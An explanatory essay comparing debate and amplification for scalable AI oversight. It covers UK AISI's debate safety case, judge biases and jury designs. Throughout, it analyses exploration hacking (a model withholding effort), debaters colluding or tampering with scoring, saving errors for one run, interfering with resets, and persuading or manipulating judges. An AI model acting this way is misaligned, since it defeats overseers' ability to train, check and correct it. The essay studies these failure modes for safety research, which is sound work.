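In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, Irving wrote that later experiments on debate and other scalable oversight methods had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He wanted more experiments with human participants, and datasets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments.

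The experiments on weaker judges support his point. They mostly relied on quotations or short critiques, and none was designed to give Bob a long argument in which every step looked probably true but one had to be false. They therefore provide little evidence about how common such arguments would be if models were trained to produce them.

Barnes and Christiano's examples also don't show how common it would be for an argument to have a flaw that neither debater can find. The most direct test is still the one their reader suggested, which is to give such arguments to other experts in the subject and count how often they find the false step.

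## Why does debate suit a safety case?

Debate suits a safety case because it is a game with stated rewards. Theorists can work out how the best players would behave, and a developer can list what must be true for a trained model to behave the same way. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published such a list in May 2025, in a sketch by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving. They did not think the argument was strong yet, and they left some evidence boxes blank. A similar argument is possible for amplification and depends on many of the same assumptions.

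### What the sketch tries to show

Earlier safety case sketches mostly argued that a model couldn't do serious harm, or that safeguards would stop it if it tried. Developers can support both arguments with tests. "An alignment safety case sketch based on debate" sets out to argue that a model able to do serious harm wouldn't do it, which is harder to test when nobody can check the model's work. It relies instead on theory about training. If correct answers earn the most reward, and training has found the answers that earn the most, then the model should answer correctly.

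Their example is a model that does AI research inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, such as how a computer-using model should store what it has seen. The model spends perhaps 12 hours on work that would take a person one or two weeks, then sends back a paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The researchers exclude questions about values and focus on the danger that the model sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

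The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play, so that neither could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time.
3. Further training while the model is in use keeps its error rate below a limit, ε.
4. A model with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

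### Has training found the best play?

When a debater's reward stops rising, training has probably converged, but not necessarily on the best play. Suppose Bob knows a good objection to Alice's answer but never raises it, because he doesn't want people to learn about it. Training can only reinforce what Bob tries, so this behavior, called exploration hacking, makes his reward level off below what he could have earned.

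UK AISI therefore requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up much reward. Nobody knew how to get one in 2025. One suggestion was to stop training Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly fell, she probably hadn't been holding back. Another was to let a weaker, trusted model make many attempts and keep the best, to roughly measure how much a debater should gain by trying more things. The researchers also strongly expected to need new methods for looking inside the model.

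They preferred this problem to detecting "scheming" because scheming is hard to define. A developer only has to show that the model isn't giving up reward, whatever its motives. But showing this helps only if the reward favours correct answers, which is the second claim.

Other parts of the first claim were weak too. Fast algorithms can find the best play in games small enough to write out as a table, but a debate between language models is far too large for that. Training might also get stuck on mediocre play even if neither model deliberately holds back. The researchers called their view that exploration hacking is the main danger "mostly a hunch" and left its evidence box blank.

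### Does the best play mean correct answers?

People can't check some of the model's answers against the truth, so the researchers compare them with those from an imaginary procedure, M, that is far too large to run. M lays out every possible argument and counterargument, and human judges settle every branch. The second claim is that the debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

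Obfuscated arguments threaten the first part, because M would eventually find the hidden error but the debaters might not. The sketch relied on prover-estimator debate to prevent this, but the proof for that protocol was still unpublished and turned out to need correcting.

M could also be wrong. It would miss truths that experienced researchers sense but can't argue for step by step. It might accept falsehoods, because judges who each see one part of an argument wouldn't notice a term changing meaning, as in the iceberg debate. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination, which catches this trick.

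The debate can only approximate M, so small errors must not change M's answer. The researchers weren't sure how to show this and left the evidence box blank. They thought a failure here would make the method less useful but not necessarily unsafe, because prover-estimator debate gives no answer when an argument is too sensitive.

Finally, M depends on good human judgement. Random mistakes should average out over training, but consistent ones won't. The researchers expected this to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. They also need the model that imitates human judges to be accurate and not to misrepresent them on purpose.

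### Why the argument covers only low stakes

Even a well-trained model may behave differently once people use it for real work. In the sketch, every answer or action still goes through a debate at that stage, and the developers retrain the model every k steps, so a new kind of error shouldn't last long.

This works only if the model can't do much damage before the next round of training. Christiano had already worked out how much damage to expect. Let r be the most that one decision can cost, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training signal, the model's total loss compared with an aligned model is at most

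O(rk√T).

Suppose the developers retrain every 100 decisions. Ignoring the constant, the loss over a million decisions is at most 100,000r, a tenth of what a model would lose by making the worst choice every time. Over 100 million decisions, the fraction falls to a hundredth. But if a single decision could destroy everything of value, r is the total possible loss, so the limit does not rule out losing everything.

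The fourth claim is that the research model works in a low-stakes setting. The argument in the sketch depends on how many errors successful sabotage would take, assuming that every error does as much harm as possible. Suppose sabotage takes 30 errors, and the model makes 1,000 decisions per run with an error rate of 1 per cent. The model then makes ten errors per run on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in a run is less than one in a million.

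However, a model could cheat by saving its errors for a single run. An average error rate of 1 per cent over 100 runs allows 1,000 errors, enough to fill one run. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the model to coordinate across runs, but UK AISI's researchers acknowledge that it might interfere with the reset. Copies of the same model might also coordinate without communicating, because they reason alike.

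As an extra check on the finished paper, a specially trained version of the model debates questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every debate. If each debate independently caught half of all false papers, about one in 1,000 would pass ten debates. But a paper that exploits a mistake all the judges share could still pass all ten.

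The last two claims both fail in high-stakes settings, where one or a few errors could be catastrophic. Retraining comes too late, and a model that behaves well only during training is much more dangerous. The researchers suggested debating several possible actions before the model takes any of them, but they were far from confident that this would be enough. They still thought a safety case for low-stakes settings was worth making, because an early system under careful restrictions might do the alignment research that later systems need.

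### A matching case for amplification

In the sketch, UK AISI names amplification once, as an alternative to debate, and doesn't compare the two. The following safety case for amplification is therefore an original construction, not UK AISI's or Christiano's. It uses the same deployment setting and replaces the first two claims with three others:

1. **Sound decomposition.** HCH, the ideal tree of people answering subquestions, mostly gives true answers to questions of this kind.
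2. **Faithful distillation.** After each round, the model's answer differs from the team's on at most a fraction δ of questions.
3. **Bounded error growth.** If the model departs from HCH on a fraction e of the subquestions, the team departs from it on at most a fraction ρe of the questions above.

Let eₙ be the fraction of questions on which the model departs from HCH after n rounds. If the first round adds only the copying error δ, then

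eₙ ≤ δ(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρⁿ⁻¹).

Suppose the model miscopies one answer in 1,000. If errors don't grow on the way up the tree, ρ is 1, and after three rounds at most 0.3 per cent of the answers are wrong by HCH's standard. If every answer needs ten correct subanswers, ρ can be 10, and the upper bound after three rounds is 11.1 per cent. After four rounds the bound is over 100 per cent, so it no longer guarantees anything about the error rate.

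The number ρ measures the same thing here as in prover-estimator debate. M and HCH are also very similar, since both are enormous trees used in place of the truth because nobody can check the truth directly.

| Part of the argument | Debate | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| The ideal gives true answers | M does | HCH does |
| The model comes close to the ideal | The debaters have found near-best play, and near-best play matches M | Each round of distillation copies the team closely |
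| Small errors stay small | Alice has a stable argument | The decomposition is stable |
| People make few systematic errors | In judging the final claims | In splitting questions, answering the simplest ones and combining the answers |
| The model stays safe in use | Further training and low stakes | Further training and low stakes |

Debate mainly replaces the claim about distillation with a claim about good play, which isn't clearly an improvement. A developer can measure distillation directly by giving the team and the model the same sample of questions and counting the differences in their answers. There is no such direct test of whether a debater could have played better. Amplification by imitation also doesn't need an exploration guarantee, because training shows the model the answer it should give. If the model learns from rewards instead, as Christiano expected in the long run, amplification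 needs that guarantee just as debate does.

In return, debate requires less of people, because it is Alice who has to find a stable argument, and training rewards her for doing so. In standard amplification, somebody has to think of a stable way to split the question, or teach H′ to do so.

UK AISI's researchers came closest to comparing debate with amplification in a reply under the forum version of the UK AISI sketch. A reader had asked why anyone needs debate if people's judgements are good enough to train on directly. The researchers answered that a judge can assess an objection they would never have thought of, and that the judge has to assess only the one subclaim the debaters chose. The first point is also a reason to prefer debate to amplification with human-written subquestions. On the second, amplification also gives people small tasks, but it has no opponent to pick out the doubtful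 ones.

The structure of a safety case favours debate less than it first appears. Debate's practical advantage is its more developed theory. Prover-estimator debate has a theorem that links a debater's reward to how often it is right, under limits on computing power, while the 2018 analysis of amplification assumed that the model learns the whole tree without error.

### Judges who make the same mistake

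Both cases depend on people not all erring in the same direction. A debater trained to win will look for questions that most judges get wrong. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tests how much a debater can gain from style alone. The researchers used language models to write debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's arguments to be wordier, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or rely on first impressions.

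The 369 participants each judged one debate. Rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect alone. The researchers kept only rewrites that changed the verdict of at least one language model, so the average effect of such tricks may be smaller. But debaters trained against human judges might find more effective ones.

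In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposed a way to tolerate a limited number of human mistakes without knowing where they are. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, so ε now bounds the human error rate. Bob may pick any set of questions up to that size and replace the human answers with whatever he likes, and Alice should win only if her argument survives those replacements.

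Alice claims that most of 99 papers support her, and she lists 66. If those 99 papers are the only questions that count, and Bob may overrule people on 10 per cent of them, he can strike out nine. That leaves 57, which is still a majority. If she had listed only 50, he could defeat her by striking out one. When the players have unlimited computing power, Irving's rule lets Alice win exactly when she has an argument that can withstand this many errors.

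The system saves a copy of Bob at the start, whom Irving calls Cliff, to stop Bob from inventing a new excuse each time. Cliff says which human answers to reject, and the system tests him on a sample of questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many. This is another use of cross-examination. The drawback is that Cliff has to anticipate a great deal before the debate begins.

The bigger difficulty is deciding which questions to count. If ε is a fraction of everything people normally ask one another, the 99 papers are a negligible share, and Bob can overrule all of them. Wei Dai illustrated this objection with the question of whether a particular computer program will ever stop. Bob can reject every helpful answer about that program because it is only one of a vast number of programs. Counting only the questions that come up in debates avoids this problem, but good debaters can then steer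 towards questions people get wrong, so there is no guarantee that people are right about most of the questions counted.

Dai also asked how anyone could choose ε when many questions have no known answers. Irving replied that developers could sometimes estimate it by having experts spend much longer on a sample of questions. Otherwise they could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful research, then lower it a little, though he said this wasn't a great option. It would be awkward in a safety case because it bases the allowance for human error on how much error the system can tolerate while still making progress, and people may make more errors than that.

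Another idea is to use several judges. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, a 2026 paper by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, gives theoretical reasons to think that systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, and that diverse juries may reduce the danger. Simple arithmetic shows why diversity matters. If seven judges make independent mistakes and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 71 per cent of the time, but on a question where each is right only 40 per cent of the time, that figure falls to 29 per cent. A debater who can find such questions does better against a jury than against one judge.

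Carro and colleagues' experiments with model judges fit this pattern. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven didn't significantly improve accuracy, and forcing panels of three identical models to agree lowered it from 49 to 44 per cent. Seven varied judges were 61 per cent accurate before they read the debate, 58 per cent after they read it, and 64 per cent after they discussed it with each other, so about half of the gain from discussion only made up for the earlier drop. These judges differed in both model and persona, so the experiment doesn't show which difference helped.

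These debates used fixed claims that the researchers had written, and nobody in the experiment searched for the worst claims a debater can reach. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues argue that a jury has to be reliable even on those claims.

Dai also worried that debaters might push people into unfamiliar philosophical questions, where people reason slowly and are hard to correct once they go wrong. Irving hoped that debaters could at least recognise when a question lies beyond what people can reliably judge. He compared this to physicists knowing roughly where Newton's theory had been tested before they had a better one. The system would then decline to answer such questions, which is safe only if its users can manage without the answers. Dai doubted that anyone could reliably identify those limits in philosophy.

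### Will trained models behave like the players in the theory?

One commenter on the sketch thought the exploration guarantee hid most of the alignment problem. Suppose a model knows a long password that people could check but would never guess. If the model withholds the password, it will never type it by chance in training, so training can't reward it for revealing the password. A guarantee that covered such cases would let people get a model to reveal anything it knows that they can verify. The commenter thought achieving this would be nearly as hard as aligning the model.

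UK AISI's researchers had called the missing guarantee a major gap, and in the discussion they defended a more limited one. If Bob colludes with Alice by ignoring a flaw, he gives up reward he could have earned by pointing it out, so a test for missed reward might expose the collusion. The researchers said less about collusion that includes the judge, but hoped to use a judge too weak to take part. The sketch also assumes a system that isn't extremely superhuman. The commenter agreed that handling some cases at some levels of ability seemed very doable, so the password example counts more against a general guarantee than against the limited one the sketch needs.

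The same commenter expected debaters to keep improving as long as training continued, which would leave developers unsure when play was good enough. The sketch's only answer is the hope that theorists will connect the best play to what ordinary training can find. Li and colleagues' newer protocol makes part of the problem easier, because under it honest play is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, but this doesn't show that training will find that strategy.

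Another commenter thought two superhuman debaters would end up in a contest of manipulation. One of the researchers replied that splitting up the argument should help, because a debater can lose over a single inconsistency and can't hide it among many other claims. The researcher was also unsure it would work and wanted to see experiments. Google DeepMind's 2026 training runs provide some evidence for both views. Debate reduced reward hacking, as Kenton and colleagues found, but without a word limit the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length. In the safety case's terms, the critic had learned to play very well, but the second claim failed because playing well against that judge didn't require being right.

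### Could a good argument make people careless?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments (2026)* criticises how alignment researchers, including those who wrote the sketch, have borrowed the safety case from other industries. Engineers normally use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Alignment researchers tend to use it to justify a finished system at release. The sketch only partly fits this description, because it requires continued training and monitoring, and UK AISI uses its gaps to decide what to research next. But it starts from one training method and sets out what would make that method safe, while an engineer would normally start from the ways the whole system could cause harm.

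A more general objection is that safety work can encourage risk-taking, an effect called risk compensation. In a forum exchange with Rohin Shah, one critic argued that debate might convince careful, well-informed people and still fail. Companies might then deploy models sooner, and governments might put less effort into stronger safety measures. The critic thought researchers should work harder to find out whether debate research does more harm than good, but didn't claim to know that it does.

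Shah replied that the same argument would count against safety work in other fields, where engineers have mostly ignored risk compensation and still made their products safer. He doubted that the inventors of seat belts thought much about it. He treated the worry that weak measures crowd out strong ones as a separate issue. He was pessimistic about getting much stronger measures in time, so he saw little to lose by working on the ones available.

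The critic thought seat belts were a poor comparison, and was worried about what manufacturers and regulators do, not about drivers going faster. People who can build a car usually understand how it fails and can learn from crashes, but developers can build an AI system without understanding it, and one failure might be impossible to recover from. Neither side had evidence about how AI companies respond to safety research, so they mostly disagreed about which comparison to trust.

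The critic asked safety teams to say loudly when a method is only the best they expect to get. UK AISI's researchers came close when they wrote that their argument wasn't very strong with current techniques and that they weren't confident they could fill the holes. A company that fills in the same safety case diagram to get its own model approved will have much less reason to draw attention to the boxes it leaves blank.

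## What reasons have been given for preferring amplification?

The clearest reason for preferring amplification is that a model trained to imitate people is not rewarded for persuading them. Cooperative answers can also combine many weak pieces of evidence, and supervising each step leaves a model less room to pursue its own aims. Another reason is that debate depends on evenly matched opponents who keep attacking each other. Most of these are advantages of amplification by imitation, which Christiano did not expect to use on its own.

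### Rewarding a model for being convincing

Debate rewards whatever persuades the judge. Irving and colleagues listed this among their own worries in 2018, under the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" Imitation doesn't reward persuasiveness in this way. If a person would answer a question about a loan with "Don't take it, the fees are too high", the model scores best by giving that answer and is penalized for giving a more persuasive one.

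Barnes told Filan that if people fall for convincing falsehoods, debate will have that problem and amplification might have it too. She thought amplification had a better chance of avoiding it by luck.

Irving and colleagues considered making debate less adversarial, for example by rewarding both debaters when both are honest. This seemed to make things worse. Since nobody can define honesty in advance, the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies and both collect the reward. The researchers also pointed out that models trained by reinforcement learning were already learning to fool their reward functions without debate.

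"AI safety via debate" acknowledged that a very capable model could talk a judge into doing something dangerous. It proposed keeping statements short, so that Alice would need many of them to manipulate the judge, and expected Bob to win by pointing out what she was doing. Dai replied that Bob would have to know about the same weakness in the judge, recognise that Alice was exploiting it, and convince the judge before the manipulation worked. Alice could also save the manipulation for questions where it would look like an ordinary argument. For example, a judge prone to conspiracy theories might be vulnerable only on history or current events. Christiano, who had co-written the paper, answered that he was "not sold on debate as a defense against this kind of attack".

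Barnes suggested several other safeguards:

- people other than the judge could watch for anything suspicious;
- the debaters could argue about whether a claim relied on a dubious persuasive technique;
- the rules could ban some styles of argument, such as political rhetoric;
- developers could avoid searching for the most persuasive argument of all, which is the one most likely to exploit a quirk in human thinking.

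She still wasn't confident this would be enough. But she thought that if people don't lean even slightly towards the truth when two equally matched debaters argue, alignment is unlikely to go well whichever method developers choose.

Imitation also copies people's blind spots, including the subquestions they never think to ask. As an example, Irving told the Future of Life Institute about experiments in which employers received pairs of résumés that were identical except for the name, and those with white-sounding names got significantly more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. A debater could point out this prejudice or exploit it, and Irving suggested checking whether a winning debater could use the name to turn the judge against a candidate.

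Irving's main reply was that a safety argument shouldn't rely on imitation. Ideally, such an argument would show that every model with the best possible training score is safe. An argument that relies on imitation being a gentle kind of training shows only that training is unlikely to find the dangerous models with that score.

Christiano's plan to add reinforcement learning also removes much of the advantage, because the model then earns reward when a person prefers its answer. According to someone who had discussed it with him by email, he saw a big problem with imitation once the team becomes too capable for the model to copy. The model can then copy the team only roughly, and somebody has to define which differences matter. Christiano and Ought, who had done most to develop amplification, both moved from imitation towards training on people's approval, and so gave up amplification's clearest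 advantage over debate.

### Many weak reasons

Suppose Alice says a painting is genuine because of ten independent clues, each of which multiplies the odds that it is genuine by 1.5. Together, they multiply the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58. If the odds were even to begin with, the painting is now 98.3 per cent likely to be genuine. Bob then shows that one clue is worthless, which lowers the figure to 97.5 per cent.

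In amplification, a person can ask about all ten clues and weigh the answers together. In the 2018 version of debate, a debater can win by refuting one point, so Bob wins even though the painting is almost certainly genuine. This rule makes short debates powerful, but it suits a mathematical proof better than a judgement based on many clues.

Irving and colleagues proposed that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that Bob can attack a weak clue only if Alice has overstated it, but Dai's objection about cherry-picking still applies. Suppose the errors in Alice's ten estimates follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, so she isn't overconfident overall. If Bob can measure five of the errors and attacks the estimate with the highest error, that estimate will be too high by 1.16 standard deviations on average.

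Dai considered letting Alice defend herself by showing that she had reasoned as well as she could in the time available. The judge would then need to know what good reasoning under a time limit looks like. Dai noted that amplification has a similar unsolved problem, which is to specify the basic reasoning that the rest of the tree builds on.

Alternatively, Alice could put all her evidence into one summary and let Bob challenge any part of it. Irving and colleagues thought this would work perfectly if the pieces of evidence combine by a simple operation such as addition, but weren't sure about other cases. It would work for the painting, since multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. It would be harder if several clues depended on one another, for example because they all came from the same dealer's records.

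Averages are a special case. Irving said it would be "super embarrassing" if a complicated alignment method couldn't quickly answer a trivial statistical question, such as how tall people are on average. Without randomness, the debaters have to keep splitting the population, as with the 1,024 measurements. With randomness, Alice states a height a, the system picks a person at random, and Alice pays a penalty equal to the squared difference between a and that person's height. Her expected penalty is

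(a − μ)² + σ²,

where μ is the true average and σ² is the variance of people's heights. She can't change σ², so she does best by stating the average. This takes two steps, however many people there are.

There is no equally neat solution for intuitive knowledge, such as a forecaster's feeling that it will rain tomorrow. Irving had some ideas but said the problem was unresolved and that, without a solution, debate might not keep up with other kinds of machine learning. Amplification may not do much better, because amplification by imitation can't solve a problem that requires flashes of insight a tree of people can't reproduce.

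Dai also expected debate to favour answers with short justifications. If the task is to write a program, a debater can show in one line that their program is faster, but may need pages to explain why it is well designed. The debaters may therefore learn to write fast but badly organised programs. Irving replied that one could equally call this a bias towards answers people can be confident of. He thought it mattered more whether debate would then give misleading answers or only less precise ones, including "I don't know".

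Christiano and Ought's Andreas Stuhlmüller preferred to start by asking how to approach a question. Irving thought this would soon lead to questions about questions about questions, while debaters can start from a concrete answer. He said he couldn't offer a great argument for optimism about amplification.

### Supervising the steps

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) distinguishes between supervising outcomes and supervising process. Outcome supervision rewards good final results and lets training change the parts of a system in whatever way improves those results. Process supervision judges whether each part is the right thing to do. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

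A model could review the evidence on iron supplements in the same way. In separate steps, it would search for studies, check whether the participants resembled the person asking, discard unreliable trials and summarise the rest. People could judge each step without waiting to see whether the supplements helped.

Ought compares this with MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level. MuZero has three neural networks, one of which looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But training adjusts all three together to win games, so what passes between them needn't mean anything to a person.

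Ought gives two reasons for supervising process. It works for questions whose outcomes take decades to appear, such as the effects of a policy, and it gives a model no measure of the final result to game. Splitting work into small, understandable steps also limits the computation that supervisors can't see, which makes it harder for a model to hide extensive knowledge from them.

Ought's argument against training on final results supports amplification, because in amplification each subanswer has to be a good answer to its own question. A debater's reward depends on the verdict at the end, so a misleading statement early in the debate can help the debater win. But Ought wasn't arguing against debate, and a debate judge doesn't wait for results either. Distillation also weakens the argument, because it trains a model to skip the steps that people supervised.

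The experimental evidence is mixed. In OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, a reward model trained on feedback about each step of a solution was much more reliable than one trained on final answers. OpenAI said it was unknown how far this result would apply beyond mathematics. In Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment, Alice's accuracy fell even when she was asked for short numbered steps.

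Ought also acknowledged that developers can almost always improve a system on any one measure by training all its parts together, and that the parts then soon lose their separate meanings. Researchers in computer vision and language processing had started with structured systems and later replaced them with ones trained as a whole. Ought hoped that if early advanced systems caused trouble, developers would return to process supervision for the most important uses, provided someone had worked out how to do it well by then.

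Process-based supervision has since spread beyond amplification. *Thoughts on process based supervision* links it to Ought and Christiano, and a January 2025 update adds that it is now also called MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"). The model aims only for immediate approval, while the approver considers long-term consequences. This doesn't require a tree of subquestions, so a researcher can accept Ought's argument without choosing amplification.

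### Hubinger's comparison

Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that researchers should concentrate on amplification by imitation before he assessed both methods in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. His main reason was that researchers know perfect training would produce HCH, which contains only people, whom designers can choose and instruct. Nobody knows what perfect play in a debate looks like. To trust debate, researchers would have to understand superhuman play in a game where people judge arbitrary pieces of text.

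Hubinger also pointed out that some positions may be easier to defend than others, whether or not they are true. This happened in Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits. Two players argued over which digit an image showed, and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that could see nothing else. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9 per cent when the players chose them. But it was unusually easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. The players could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest player couldn't show the judge a dark spot where an 8 would have been bright.

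Hubinger's second reason concerned deception. He calls a model myopic if it chooses its output by comparing it with a fixed standard, such as what HCH would say, rather than for the effects the output will have. A deceptive model has to choose its output for its effects, so developers could rule out deception by checking that a model is myopic, which may be easier than looking for deception directly. In amplification by imitation, developers could check this at every step. A debater has to plan ahead within a debate, so developers could at most check that it isn't trying to influence what happens afterwards, and Hubinger thought even that might be difficult to enforce.

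In the version of debate he considered, the second debater has to defend the second most likely answer, using arguments it doesn't believe. That makes it hard to train the debater not to deceive without also training it not to play the game. This objection depends on the rules, because the 2018 proposal lets both debaters give the same answer.

He also saw advantages in debate. He thought that with cross-examination it might solve harder problems, and that the success of self-play in games such as Go suggested it could train efficiently, although the need for human judges would slow it down.

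William Saunders, who later worked on OpenAI's self-critiquing models, partly agreed with Hubinger. He thought imitation is probably safer than debate if people can split a problem without searching for the highest-scoring answer. But he worried that many problems, including finding better ways to split questions, need such a search, which would reintroduce the dangers. Designers could forbid people in the tree to run these searches, but then the tree might not be able to do much. Another commenter noted that HCH would be trivially safe if it answered only simple arithmetic questions. A third pointed out that society also consists of people, yet often does things that no intelligent person would choose.

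Hubinger described a way to combine the two methods, in which one model trains both to imitate the team and to win debates. In its simplest form, training minimises

(1 − w) × imitation loss + w × debate loss,

and w gradually falls to zero. Debate provides a richer training signal early on, while perfect training still leads to HCH. The risk is that the model learns to trick people in the debates before w reaches zero.

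### One black swan

Irving told the Future of Life Institute that "maybe the biggest advantage to amplification" was that debate has to assume strong debaters. Suppose Alice says there are no black swans, when exactly one exists. Bob can win in a single move by pointing to it, but if he can't find it, Alice's false claim stands.

In amplification, the person could divide the world into ten regions, divide each of those into ten, and so on. After nine rounds there are a billion small areas, each searched by a separate copy of the model, so no copy has to be a very strong searcher. Each copy does have to be reliable, though, because if it misses the swan, there is no opponent to correct it.

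The debaters also have to be about equally strong. Using one model for both sides helps, but Christiano noted that the same model may be better at arguing one side than the other.

The order of play can also matter. When the liar in the digit experiment had to commit to one false digit, the honest player won 87.4 per cent of the time if it moved first and 90.4 per cent if it moved second. Irving and colleagues suggested having both players move at once, giving the disadvantaged side extra points, as in Go, or playing a second debate with the order reversed, which doubles the judge's reading. None of these changes helps when a lie is easier to defend than the truth.

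A debater who is losing may also take risks. Suppose careful play is certain to lose narrowly, with a score of −0.1. A lie has a 30 per cent chance of winning by 0.2 and a 70 per cent chance of losing by 0.8, so its average score is −0.5. If only winning counts, the lie is better, because careful play never wins. If debaters are rewarded by score, careful play is better, but the judge then has to decide how much better one side was, which is harder than naming a winner.

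### Debaters who stop attacking

Bob normally loses reward if he lets a false claim pass. But if Alice broke into the software that runs the debate, she could change the scores so that both of them always win. Irving and colleagues noted that Bob could win by reporting the attempt, but this helps only if he does so before it succeeds.

If the debaters, Alice and Bob, can read each other's activations, training has to treat those activations as fixed inputs. Otherwise, Alice could learn to arrange hers to influence Bob. Irving hoped Bob could eventually point to the part of Alice's thinking that showed why she had made a claim. Without reliable tools for this, Bob could accuse her of malicious thoughts and the judge couldn't check whether she had any. An advanced model's thoughts may also be so complicated that people would need debate or amplification to understand them.

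Amplification has no pair of opponents who could agree to stay quiet, but one corrupted participant can corrupt others in the tree. Saunders described an input that corrupts whoever reads it, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat. The first person or model to read it could pass it on to the others. Designers could limit this by showing each participant only a little text at a time, much as short statements are meant to protect a debate judge. However, Hubinger doubted that a tree with such tight limits could do much.

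### Problems that don't split

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that people can split hard problems well enough for methods of this kind to work. He accepts that assembly lines and competitive markets divide work successfully, but asks whether a group can achieve as much as a talented individual if nobody in it does more than a small part of the work. Solving alignment would involve many subproblems, and one that can't be split is enough to stop the whole project. If there were 50, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being splittable, the chance that all of them could be split would be only about 8 per cent.

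This objection is more damaging to amplification than to debate, because in amplification the team has to produce the answer from small pieces. In a debate, Alice can find her answer any way she likes, and only her argument has to break down into parts the judge can check. A mathematician may find a proof through an insight that no committee would have had, and other people can still check it line by line. Debate has less of an advantage on questions such as whether a research plan deserves ten years of work, where the best case for the answer may rest on experience that neither debater can break into steps.
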